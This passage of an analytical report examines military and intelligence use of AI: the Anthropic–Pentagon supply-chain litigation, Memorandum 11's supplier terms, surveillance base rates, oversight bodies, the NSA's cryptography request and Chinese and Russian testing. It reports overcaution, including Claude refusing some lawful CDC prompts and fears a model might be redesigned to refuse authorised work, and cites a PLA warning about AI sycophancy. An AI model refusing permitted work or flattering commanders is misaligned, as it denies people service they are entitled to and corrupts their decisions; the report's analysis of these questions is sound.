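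| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law on supply-chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| View of the risk | The Pentagon had no sound basis for expecting sabotage, and punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse authorised work |

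Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

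The case was still open in late November 2026, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. At the start of December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the California court had rejected the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

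Both courts had to consider what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. In California, the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account that it can't see the military's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model the military has deployed. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model and persuade the Pentagon to install it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

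The Pentagon could therefore look for unwanted changes in any new version. But a model might refuse an unusual order that no tester had thought to try. At a hearing in May, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a good argument for testing models more thoroughly, but a weaker one for excluding only Anthropic, because every supplier's large model is a black box. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers in that the Pentagon distrusted it, and the two courts judged that distrust very differently.

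A model's refusals can get in the way of lawful work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign of malice. But a military unit couldn't always wait for a supplier to fix such a problem.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it had accepted "all lawful purposes" but would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve employees with security clearances. Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

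If OpenAI's description is right, it kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic's two limits were only contractual, and it had no way to see whether the military obeyed them. A safeguard run by the supplier can block a prohibited request, but if set badly it can also block a lawful one. The Pentagon evidently found that arrangement easier to accept than a written prohibition, perhaps because OpenAI had agreed in principle that the law would set the limits.

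Given Hegseth's order, the other companies selling AI services for the Pentagon's classified networks have presumably accepted some version of the clause, but outsiders can't compare the exceptions without the full contracts. A company may reasonably accept broad terms because it trusts the Pentagon's lawyers and testers, or because it expects a rival to accept the terms if it refuses.

The sanctions made refusal look much more expensive. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, compared with $200 million for the agreement itself. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, joined three others in arguing that the designation placed significant compliance burdens on other firms. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so a company that accepts every military use may face opposition from its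 own staff.

### The memorandum's terms for suppliers

In June 2026 the White House turned some of the Pentagon's complaints into general policy. Under Memorandum 11, agencies must use contract clauses or other means to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.

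The rule on changes should help testers, because a supplier that replaced a model without telling them could make months of their work worthless. The rule on disabling a system is harder to judge. A unit under attack has good reason to want software that its supplier can't switch off. But if the supplier finds that its model has started confusing ambulances with rocket launchers, it can only warn the government and rely on it to act quickly.

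The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, as far as the law allows. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency that ends a contract for convenience normally pays for the work already done. If it ends the contract for default, the company may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", and must report each one to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

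The Council on Foreign Relations describes this part of the memorandum as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. That reading is plausible given the dispute with Anthropic, but the memorandum never mentions usage policies. It prohibits a company from having the "capability" to prevent use, and a written restriction that the company can't enforce may not count as a capability. The memorandum's call to adopt frontier models "without delay" could also be used against a supplier that wants more time for testing. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements, which may settle some of these questions.

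Suppliers also have to reconcile this with the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing and with an executive order on AI security that Trump had signed three days earlier. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It* argues that the two documents together give companies competing instructions, to secure their systems and to deliver them quickly. A firm can cite the first instruction when it delays a release to fix a security flaw, but an impatient customer can still cite the second to press for delivery.

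### A safety check or a veto

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles an aircraft manufacturer's limits on speed or altitude. The manufacturer knows how the aircraft behaves near those limits, and a customer who ignores them may get people killed. If the Pentagon's testers have too little time or too few staff, the supplier may be the only organisation that has studied a fault closely. A deadly error by Claude could also frighten off civilian customers, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to avoid one.

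The comparison is limited, because an air force can test an aircraft itself and decide to fly it faster in an emergency. Anthropic's prohibition would have applied even if military testers had found Claude reliable enough, unless the company agreed to an exception. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and they don't answer for soldiers who die because a system was unavailable. They may also be too cautious, like officials who expect more blame for a failure than for a delay.

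Hegseth's objection is stronger still for domestic surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude would collect too much by mistake, but it also thought existing law was inadequate. Reliability tests can't settle how much surveillance a country should allow, and in a democracy Congress would normally decide that. Anthropic could reply that Congress may take years to act, and that in the meantime a company doesn't have to help with something it considers wrong.

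An AI company's influence over the military depends largely on whether the military can buy from its rivals. A company that refuses to sell for one purpose has no veto if its rivals will sell for it. But until May 2026 the Pentagon had only one supplier cleared for its most highly classified networks, and replacing a model in the middle of a war takes time, so a limit from that supplier could have worked much like a veto, at least for some months. Now that the Pentagon has cleared eight, it has less to fear from any one company's limits and less need to listen when a company says its model isn't ready.

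## Whether intelligence agencies demand more accuracy

Intelligence agencies use many of the same models as the armed forces. Some errors harm the agencies far more than others. An agency that misinforms a president may lose the president's trust. If its surveillance software flags the wrong traveller, an analyst wastes an hour, though the traveller may lose a visa and never learn why. When an agency breaks into a foreign network, it worries most about being detected.

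### Reports for leaders

American agencies told President George W. Bush in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about such weapons. By then Congress had created the post of Director of National Intelligence, partly to improve analysis. In 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis.

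Under the directive, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and state how uncertain they are. The directive also defines words for probability, so "likely" means a 55–80% chance, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%.

These definitions make it possible to check analysts' accuracy. If they call 100 separate events "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should happen. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 Canadian forecasts this way in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The analysts did very well, and their main fault was underconfidence, especially on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. People who fear making a conspicuous mistake might well behave this way. An agency could test a model the same way, using questions with known answers that the model has had no access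 to.

Language models make some of the standards harder to meet. A model may write "very likely" because reports often use the phrase, without having estimated a probability, or cite a document that doesn't support its claim. An analyst can catch these errors by opening every source, but that takes up much of the time the model saved. The CIA's planned software for checking drafts could find a missing source or a misused word, but it would help less with a source who lies, because a lie can be cited correctly. For example, much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, known as Curveball, who had made them up.

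Accuracy doesn't always earn officials a better reputation either. The head of the DIA lost his job after his agency contradicted President Trump about the bombing of Iran. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council contradicted the administration's account of Venezuela's links to a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, analysts who saw this happen have grounds to worry more about writing an unwelcome report than about writing a mistaken one.

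### A million people and 100 threats

Surveillance involves far more people, and very few of them are dangerous. Suppose an agency screens a million people, of whom 100 are threats. Its software is 99% accurate, meaning it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
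| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The software finds almost every threat, but only about 1% of the people it flags are threats (99 ÷ 10,098). Innocent people so outnumber dangerous ones that a small error rate among the innocent produces about 100 false alarms for every correct one. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a product whose alarms are nearly always wrong.

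After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA sent the FBI leads from its warrantless surveillance programme. According to a 2009 report by several inspectors general, declassified in 2015, the FBI later examined a sample of the leads from 2001 to 2004 and found that 1.2% had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. This figure measures usefulness, which isn't quite the same as precision, and the programme didn't use modern AI. But FBI agents had to follow up the leads, so the NSA had little reason to send fewer.

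In the example, an analyst who spent an hour on each flag would need 10,098 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work. If the agency instead passed every flag to the police for a 40-hour investigation, the police would need about 224 officers for a year. Taxpayers cover those salaries, and the 9,999 innocent people are harmed by searches, refused visas or jobs they don't get.

Whether an agency follows up a flag depends on whether it counts the harm to innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding a real threat is worth 1,000 and each check takes an hour of an analyst's time, worth 1. If a flag has a 0.98% chance of being right, following it up brings an average benefit of 9.8, so the agency should check every one. Now suppose that checking an innocent person also does them 20 units of harm, none of which the agency bears. Since more than 99% of the flagged people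 are innocent, the average loss from a check rises from 1 to nearly 21, and society would be better off if the agency ignored most of these flags.

The agency's fear of blame widens the gap. If the one dangerous person the software cleared goes on to kill people, there will be an inquiry into how the agency missed them, but probably none into the other 9,999 files. The agency will therefore prefer software that flags too many people, at least until its analysts are so busy with false alarms that they overlook real threats.

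A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If another program, also 99% accurate, examines only the 10,098 flagged people, it will leave about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people flagged, so roughly half of the remaining flags will be right. As with reviewers of targets, this works only if the two programs make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same phone records.

### Operations that must stay hidden

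In covert and cyber operations, an error can reveal the whole operation, which gives agencies a stronger reason to test. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. They also wrote it to do damage only when it detected a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so most of the computers it infected were unharmed. But it spread far beyond the plant, and a security company in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

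Stuxnet was a fixed program with no AI, and its makers could test it against a copy of the target. An AI agent that chose its own route through a network might take a different one each time, so a rehearsal would reveal less about the real attack.

Fear of discovery also protects outsiders only from errors that somebody notices. Software that copied files from the wrong company without being noticed would do the agency little harm. Secrecy makes testing harder too, because every extra tester is another person who knows about the operation. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber operations, so the main public rules on AI in this area came from a framework that the White House has since withdrawn.

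### What Memorandum 11 replaced

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 came with a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), explains that the framework banned some uses of AI, marked others as "high-impact" and set minimum practices for managing their risks. Memorandum 11 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance".

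The banned uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. The high-impact uses included labelling a person as a suspected terrorist when the label could affect their liberty, job or immigration status. For these uses, an agency had to weigh the risks against the benefits, test the system under realistic conditions, have people outside the project evaluate it, train its operators and keep monitoring it. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

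| Use of AI | 2024 framework | Public text of Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Banned | Bans censorship and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
| Inferring emotions | Banned, with narrow exceptions | No specific rule |
| Issuing an intelligence report based only on AI output | Banned unless the report warned its readers | No specific rule |
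| Labelling someone a suspected terrorist | High-impact, so the minimum practices applied | General duty to test all AI |
| Malicious software that AI rewrites in ways that could make it spread by itself | High-impact | General duty to test all AI |

The old rule on warning readers matters more now that the CIA has produced its first AI-generated report. Directive 203, which Memorandum 11 doesn't mention, partly overlaps with the old rule because it still requires analysts to describe the sources and methods behind a judgment. But readers who aren't told plainly that AI wrote the whole report may think an analyst wrote it.

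EPIC complains that the new memorandum contains no framework to protect people's rights, which is true of the public text. However, the White House ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, and asked for it to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, also require tests, impact assessments and monitoring for high-impact AI. A policy modelled on them would restore many of the lost practices, but not the list of bans, because the civilian rules don't have one. A classified annex, due at the same time, may contain further limits.

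EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the country. That wording could affect testing too, because an agency that measures false positives only among citizens may miss a much higher error rate among immigrants, whose names the software may match less reliably.

Horowitz's view that the memorandum brings more continuity than change seems right about weapons and the chain of command. It is harder to accept for surveillance, where a general duty to obey the law has replaced specific bans. Losing some of those bans changes little, because they covered only "unlawful" conduct. But the rule on inferring emotions went further than existing law, so losing it could change what agencies do.

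### The testing methods due in October 2026

The standard testing methods ordered in Memorandum 11 could improve accuracy more than the old framework did. With a common method, one agency could use another's results, and a supplier would find it harder to choose the test that makes its product look best.

The Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October 2026 to submit the methods to two White House officials for review. It is unclear whether they did. The White House promised publication only "where appropriate", so the officials could have received the methods on time and kept them secret.

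Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, sees the order as part of a larger change. The Biden administration had frontier models tested voluntarily by a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whereas the new approach brings testing "in-house" (Nguyen and Horowitz). The NSA's testers can use real intercepts, which no civilian laboratory could, so their results should better reflect actual performance. But they work for an organisation that wants to use the software, and outsiders can't check their work, which strengthens Nguyen's case for independent evaluation.

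Intelligence agencies have published little about the tests they run on AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued ethical principles for AI in 2020, with a list of questions for officials to ask about a system's data, testing and limits. The NSA's AI Security Center has published advice with allied agencies on protecting AI from theft and tampering. These documents describe good practice but give no error rates for systems in use.

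The NSA's best-known tests, like the Commerce Department's tests of frontier models, measure how dangerous a model could be and provide little evidence of how often it mistranslates a phone call. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the NSA to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of commercial models, and invited companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

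Agencies have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A terrorist group that knew which dialect confused the software would switch to that dialect. But an agency could still publish how many systems it had tested, how many had failed and how many of those it had used anyway, without revealing anything an enemy could exploit.

### Who checks secret agencies

People wrongly flagged by surveillance software can't complain about a mistake they don't know about, and journalists rarely see the evidence. Finding these mistakes is therefore mostly left to a few official bodies with access to secret files.

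| Body | What it can do about faulty AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Read secret files, interview staff and audit error rates | The president can dismiss them, and some agency heads can block an inquiry |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Review counterterrorism programmes and publish its findings | It can't function fully without three members |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Demand answers, withhold money and change the law | They depend heavily on what the agencies tell them |
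| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Have judges approve surveillance beforehand, and inspect it afterwards | The judges approve the surveillance, not the accuracy of the software |

The privacy board's review of the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows that a check on accuracy can help end a programme. In 2014 the board found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The board was only partly responsible, because Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the programme notorious, but few outsiders could have found out whether it worked.

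The board has been much weaker since January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. Only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams, and the board needs three for a quorum. It can regain a quorum only if the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, so the president can keep the board that reviews his agencies weak by not nominating anyone.

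Inspectors general work inside the agencies, which gives them the best access to error rates. An inspector general could take 500 of the 10,098 flags in the earlier example, have specialists investigate them thoroughly and report how many were right. But the CIA's director can stop such an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, though the director must explain the decision to the intelligence committees. President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, so their successors know they could be dismissed too.

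The committees have the most power, since they can refuse to fund a system, but they have less time and technical expertise. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may inform only eight leaders of Congress, who can't easily ask an engineer whether what they have heard makes sense.

Britain relies more on judges. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for the most intrusive surveillance normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner has approved it. The commissioner considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and the base rate is directly relevant to that decision. A search is hard to call proportionate if 99% of the people it flags are innocent, unless the next step does them very little harm. But the commissioner has to know to ask what share of the people flagged are innocent, and the agency has to have measured it. The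 Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a panel of technical advisers who can help with this.

The Act also partly addresses the problem of victims who never find out. If the commissioner finds that a serious error has significantly harmed someone, and decides that telling them is in the public interest, the commissioner must tell them about the error and their right to go to a tribunal. An earlier British watchdog found that the police had arrested innocent people because of mistyped internet addresses. The police made those mistakes, not the intelligence agencies, and people who are arrested at least know that something is wrong. It is less certain that anyone would notice a similar mistake in secret software, because the commissioner can report only the errors that inspectors find or the agencies admit.

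### The NSA's request to stop code-breaking research

The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The report relied on unnamed sources. By 8 December the agency had objected that it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

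Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and military orders, and AI has become good at finding its weaknesses. In July 2026, researchers using a Claude model found a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes both findings, neither of which affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was already replacing its old encryption with "post-quantum" methods, designed to resist future quantum computers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

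The later findings were more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had told the government, which consulted them on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained how badly the flaws damage them. VandeHei reports that the companies hadn't broken the main forms of encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

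Accuracy is unusually easy to judge in code-breaking, because a key either decrypts the message or doesn't. Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code, although subtler results like the one on AES still need experts. An enemy could therefore use an unreliable model for this work and discard the wrong answers with almost no effort.

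It isn't clear how much the NSA's request changed. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI's chief research officer had also told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematics that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The companies may have had their own reasons to stop. In their statement of 5 December, they announced restricted access and tighter security but no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

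The most obvious thing for the NSA to protect is American secrets. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, the agency warned in an advisory that DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, describes. They can store what they can't yet read and wait. Cryptographers use a simple rule for this danger, which the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. Some secrets will leak if

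***x* + *y* > *z***

Suppose secrets must last 10 years and replacing the encryption takes four, which roughly fits the 2030 federal deadline reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The old encryption then has to hold for 14 years. The NSA can shorten *y* by making everyone upgrade sooner, which it urged them to do on 2 December. But upgrading doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Only a larger *z* can, so the agency has a good reason to want slower research as well as faster upgrades.

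A pause increases *z* only if the paused companies would otherwise have been the first to enable a break. Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses on their own. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the American companies' work, in which case the research might hasten the danger. A small team with strict security would reduce the risk of theft but leave fewer people looking for flaws that others may already be exploiting.

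The NSA may also have been protecting its ability to read other countries' messages. It breaks codes as well as making them, and a weakness in a code is most useful to it while nobody else knows about it. According to the Reuters sources that Faisal cites, the agency has considered requiring security clearances for sensitive work, limiting what commercial users of AI can find, and getting a "first look" at significant results. These rules would keep dangerous findings from China and also give the NSA time to use them.

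The agency's public warning is evidence against espionage as its main motive. The warning encouraged foreign governments to upgrade too, and an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the flaws could have kept quiet. It could still want both security and espionage, and it has had both before. In the 1970s, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful attack while designing DES, a civilian cipher. They made DES resist the attack and, at the NSA's request, kept it secret. Academics rediscovered it only around 1990. Until then, DES users were protected against it, and the NSA presumably had an advantage against weaker ciphers.

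That secret lasted because very few people in the 1970s could do the research. Today a company or a foreign government can rent the computers it needs, and within months it may be able to download a model capable of the work. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that critics in industry and independent experts think controls would damage national security. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) gives their objection as "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

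The NSA seems to be continuing its own research. Faisal, again citing The New York Times, writes that the agency has spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and has kept the results closely guarded. That makes sense if it trusts its own security more than the companies'. The request is therefore evidence that the NSA is cautious about other people's research, but it is little evidence of how carefully the agency tests the AI its analysts use.

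If the NSA does get a first look, its motives will be easier to judge from how long it takes to warn the public. VandeHei says that the private discussions behind December's warning began in the summer, and that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. An inspector general with access to the dates could find out what the agency did with the findings between receiving them and warning the public.

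## How China, Russia and US allies make the same choice

Officials who want to field AI quickly often assume that rivals do so with fewer checks. The White House claimed in Memorandum 11 that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum named no country and cited no evidence. Its claim is about oversight, but the argument for speed depends more on testing, and an army can have either without the other. It could test a drone for years and then let it choose its own targets, or put an officer in charge of an untested program.

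### What Chinese experts write

Before writing *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick asked American officials and company staff why they believed China cared less about AI's risks. He told Lawfare that their answers never quite satisfied him, so he spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts write for each other.

He focused on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), its universities or the defence industry wrote at least 36 of them. Many authors worried that AI they couldn't explain or predict would hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake. They also thought China tested AI poorly. They complained that trials were expensive and standards were missing, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Most believed that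 China was behind the United States, although many Americans feared the opposite.

For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read more than 100 newer articles on behalf of RAND, an American research organisation. Chinese authors still worried about reliability, including made-up answers and mistakes so unlike human ones that users might overlook them. But Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or loss of control over AI, which had worried most of the authors Bresnick studied.

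The difference between the two studies is probably due partly to how they chose their articles, though Chinese opinion may also have changed. Bresnick searched for AI with terms such as "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find authors who worry about escalation. Wang and colleagues took their articles from 16 journals with links to the PLA.

Neither study can show how the PLA tests its weapons, because censors may remove some criticism from the articles and the experts who write them may know nothing about secret programmes. The articles are good evidence that Chinese experts care about testing, but they give little reason to believe the PLA does it well, since an expert who calls for better tests presumably thinks the present ones are bad.

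### What the PLA buys

Purchasing records give more direct evidence of what the PLA does in practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had fairly small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver.

Probasco and colleagues think that many of the requests were for trials and that the PLA didn't expect every product to succeed, so those deadlines don't necessarily prove haste. Buying a little and trying it before deciding whether to buy more is a kind of testing, and the Pentagon has done the same with Maven's suppliers.

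Some requests also set precise standards. One, apparently for guarding military bases, asked for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. A buyer who specifies an error rate gives testers something to measure, which the Pentagon failed to do when it first funded Maven.

The requests don't show whether anyone then measured it. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how the products performed in tests, and they found no requests for major weapons. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records but couldn't establish whether all the products had been built, and the extent of their deployment is a state secret, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

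### Leaders who distrust their commanders

China's leader, Xi Jinping, doesn't fully trust his officers, which gives him a reason to want military AI soon that has little to do with the United States. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into two of the most senior generals. That left the commission that runs the PLA with only two of its seven members (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). One is Xi, and the other has spent his career investigating misconduct and has never commanded troops in the field.

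The PLA doubts its officers' skill as well as their loyalty. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want software that recommends decisions partly because it could make up for some of these weaknesses. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) adds that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the party to use AI in command to bypass disloyal ones. For Xi, *D* therefore includes relying for another month on people he distrusts.

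Commanders have more reason to wait. They would have to answer for the software's mistakes, and they have had little chance to see how it behaves in combat, because China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades. Some of the writers Bresnick studied complained that exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a program that learns from exercises may behave differently in a war.

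Officers may also want to protect their own authority. Lim found that the number of articles in the PLA's official newspaper that explicitly give a human commander the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That was only slightly faster than the increase in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same period. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper also warned in June 2026 that AI which tells commanders what they want to hear is a "severe threat" to their decisions.

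The newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so these articles give the PLA's official position and can't show what its units do. China's diplomatic statements have the same limitation. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapons must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about America's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so he had an interest in making China look more responsible than America.

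Xi's purges could also make Chinese tests less useful. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to hide a failure, and at the end of 2025 the commission issued rules against "fabricated training results". If officers conceal a third of the failures they find, tests that should remove 75% of the risk remove only 50%, and may no longer be worth the delay. Lim worries that false reports will also end up in the data that decision software relies on. Systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as a program that tracks submarines, should be affected less.

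### Russia's tests at the front

Russia has the combat experience that China lacks, and it uses the war in Ukraine to decide which drones to build. Working in garages, civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved effective in combat. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model. By contrast, the established drone maker Kronshtadt had been promoting swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it ever fielded one. By August 2025, the company seemed to be heading for bankruptcy.

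So Russia does test its drones, in that it drops designs that don't work. But a manufacturer mainly learns from combat whether its drone hits Ukrainian forces. It learns much less about how often the drone mistakes a civilian car for a military one, unless somebody counts those mistakes, and Russia has little incentive to.

The V2U is the strongest evidence for the White House's claim. CSIS concludes that it is probably fully autonomous, and that Russia has kept developing and using it even though it has killed or injured civilians. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. That month Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones matching the V2U's description each day, in "test configurations" of two to six, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not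 Here Yet* (2025). If these were tests, Ukrainians suffered most of the harm when the drones chose the wrong target.

Most Russian drones with AI are less independent. A Molniya's operator picks the target, and the software takes over only for the final approach. The Russian military rates its software for images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but its language software at only 1 to 3, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The military hasn't published the tests behind those ratings. A draft Russian law of March 2026 would regulate civilian AI but exempt defence.

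Testing at the front hasn't always been quick, either. In 2023, Russia introduced a version of its Lancet drone that could lock on to targets. A video from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. Breaking Defense reported in early 2024 that neither Russia's nor Ukraine's AI drones seemed to have had a measurable effect after more than four months at the front. Both countries turned to fibre-optic drones while they waited for the software to improve.

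### How thin the Russian evidence is

CSIS drew on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Engineers who post about a drone may exaggerate its abilities, and Ukrainian officials may want to emphasise the danger. Evidence from captured hardware is harder to dispute, and it shows that V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, while those recovered in October and November did not.

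A missing modem is good evidence that nobody could stop the drone after launch. It doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because an operator could have loaded one beforehand. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, but someone may have programmed them to look for petrol stations. CSIS also relies on the drones' software and their behaviour in flight, which makes its conclusion more convincing.

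Two other articles reached different conclusions. An earlier, undated CSIS article, *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, found little reason to think that Russia was using such weapons yet. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, also undated, drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts and reported that no weapon combined every step from navigation to attack. Russian drones have changed quickly, so all three may have been reasonable when they appeared. But they concern what the drones can do, and how much the V2U's makers tested it before its first flight over Ukraine remains unknown.

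### Rules in Britain, NATO and Australia

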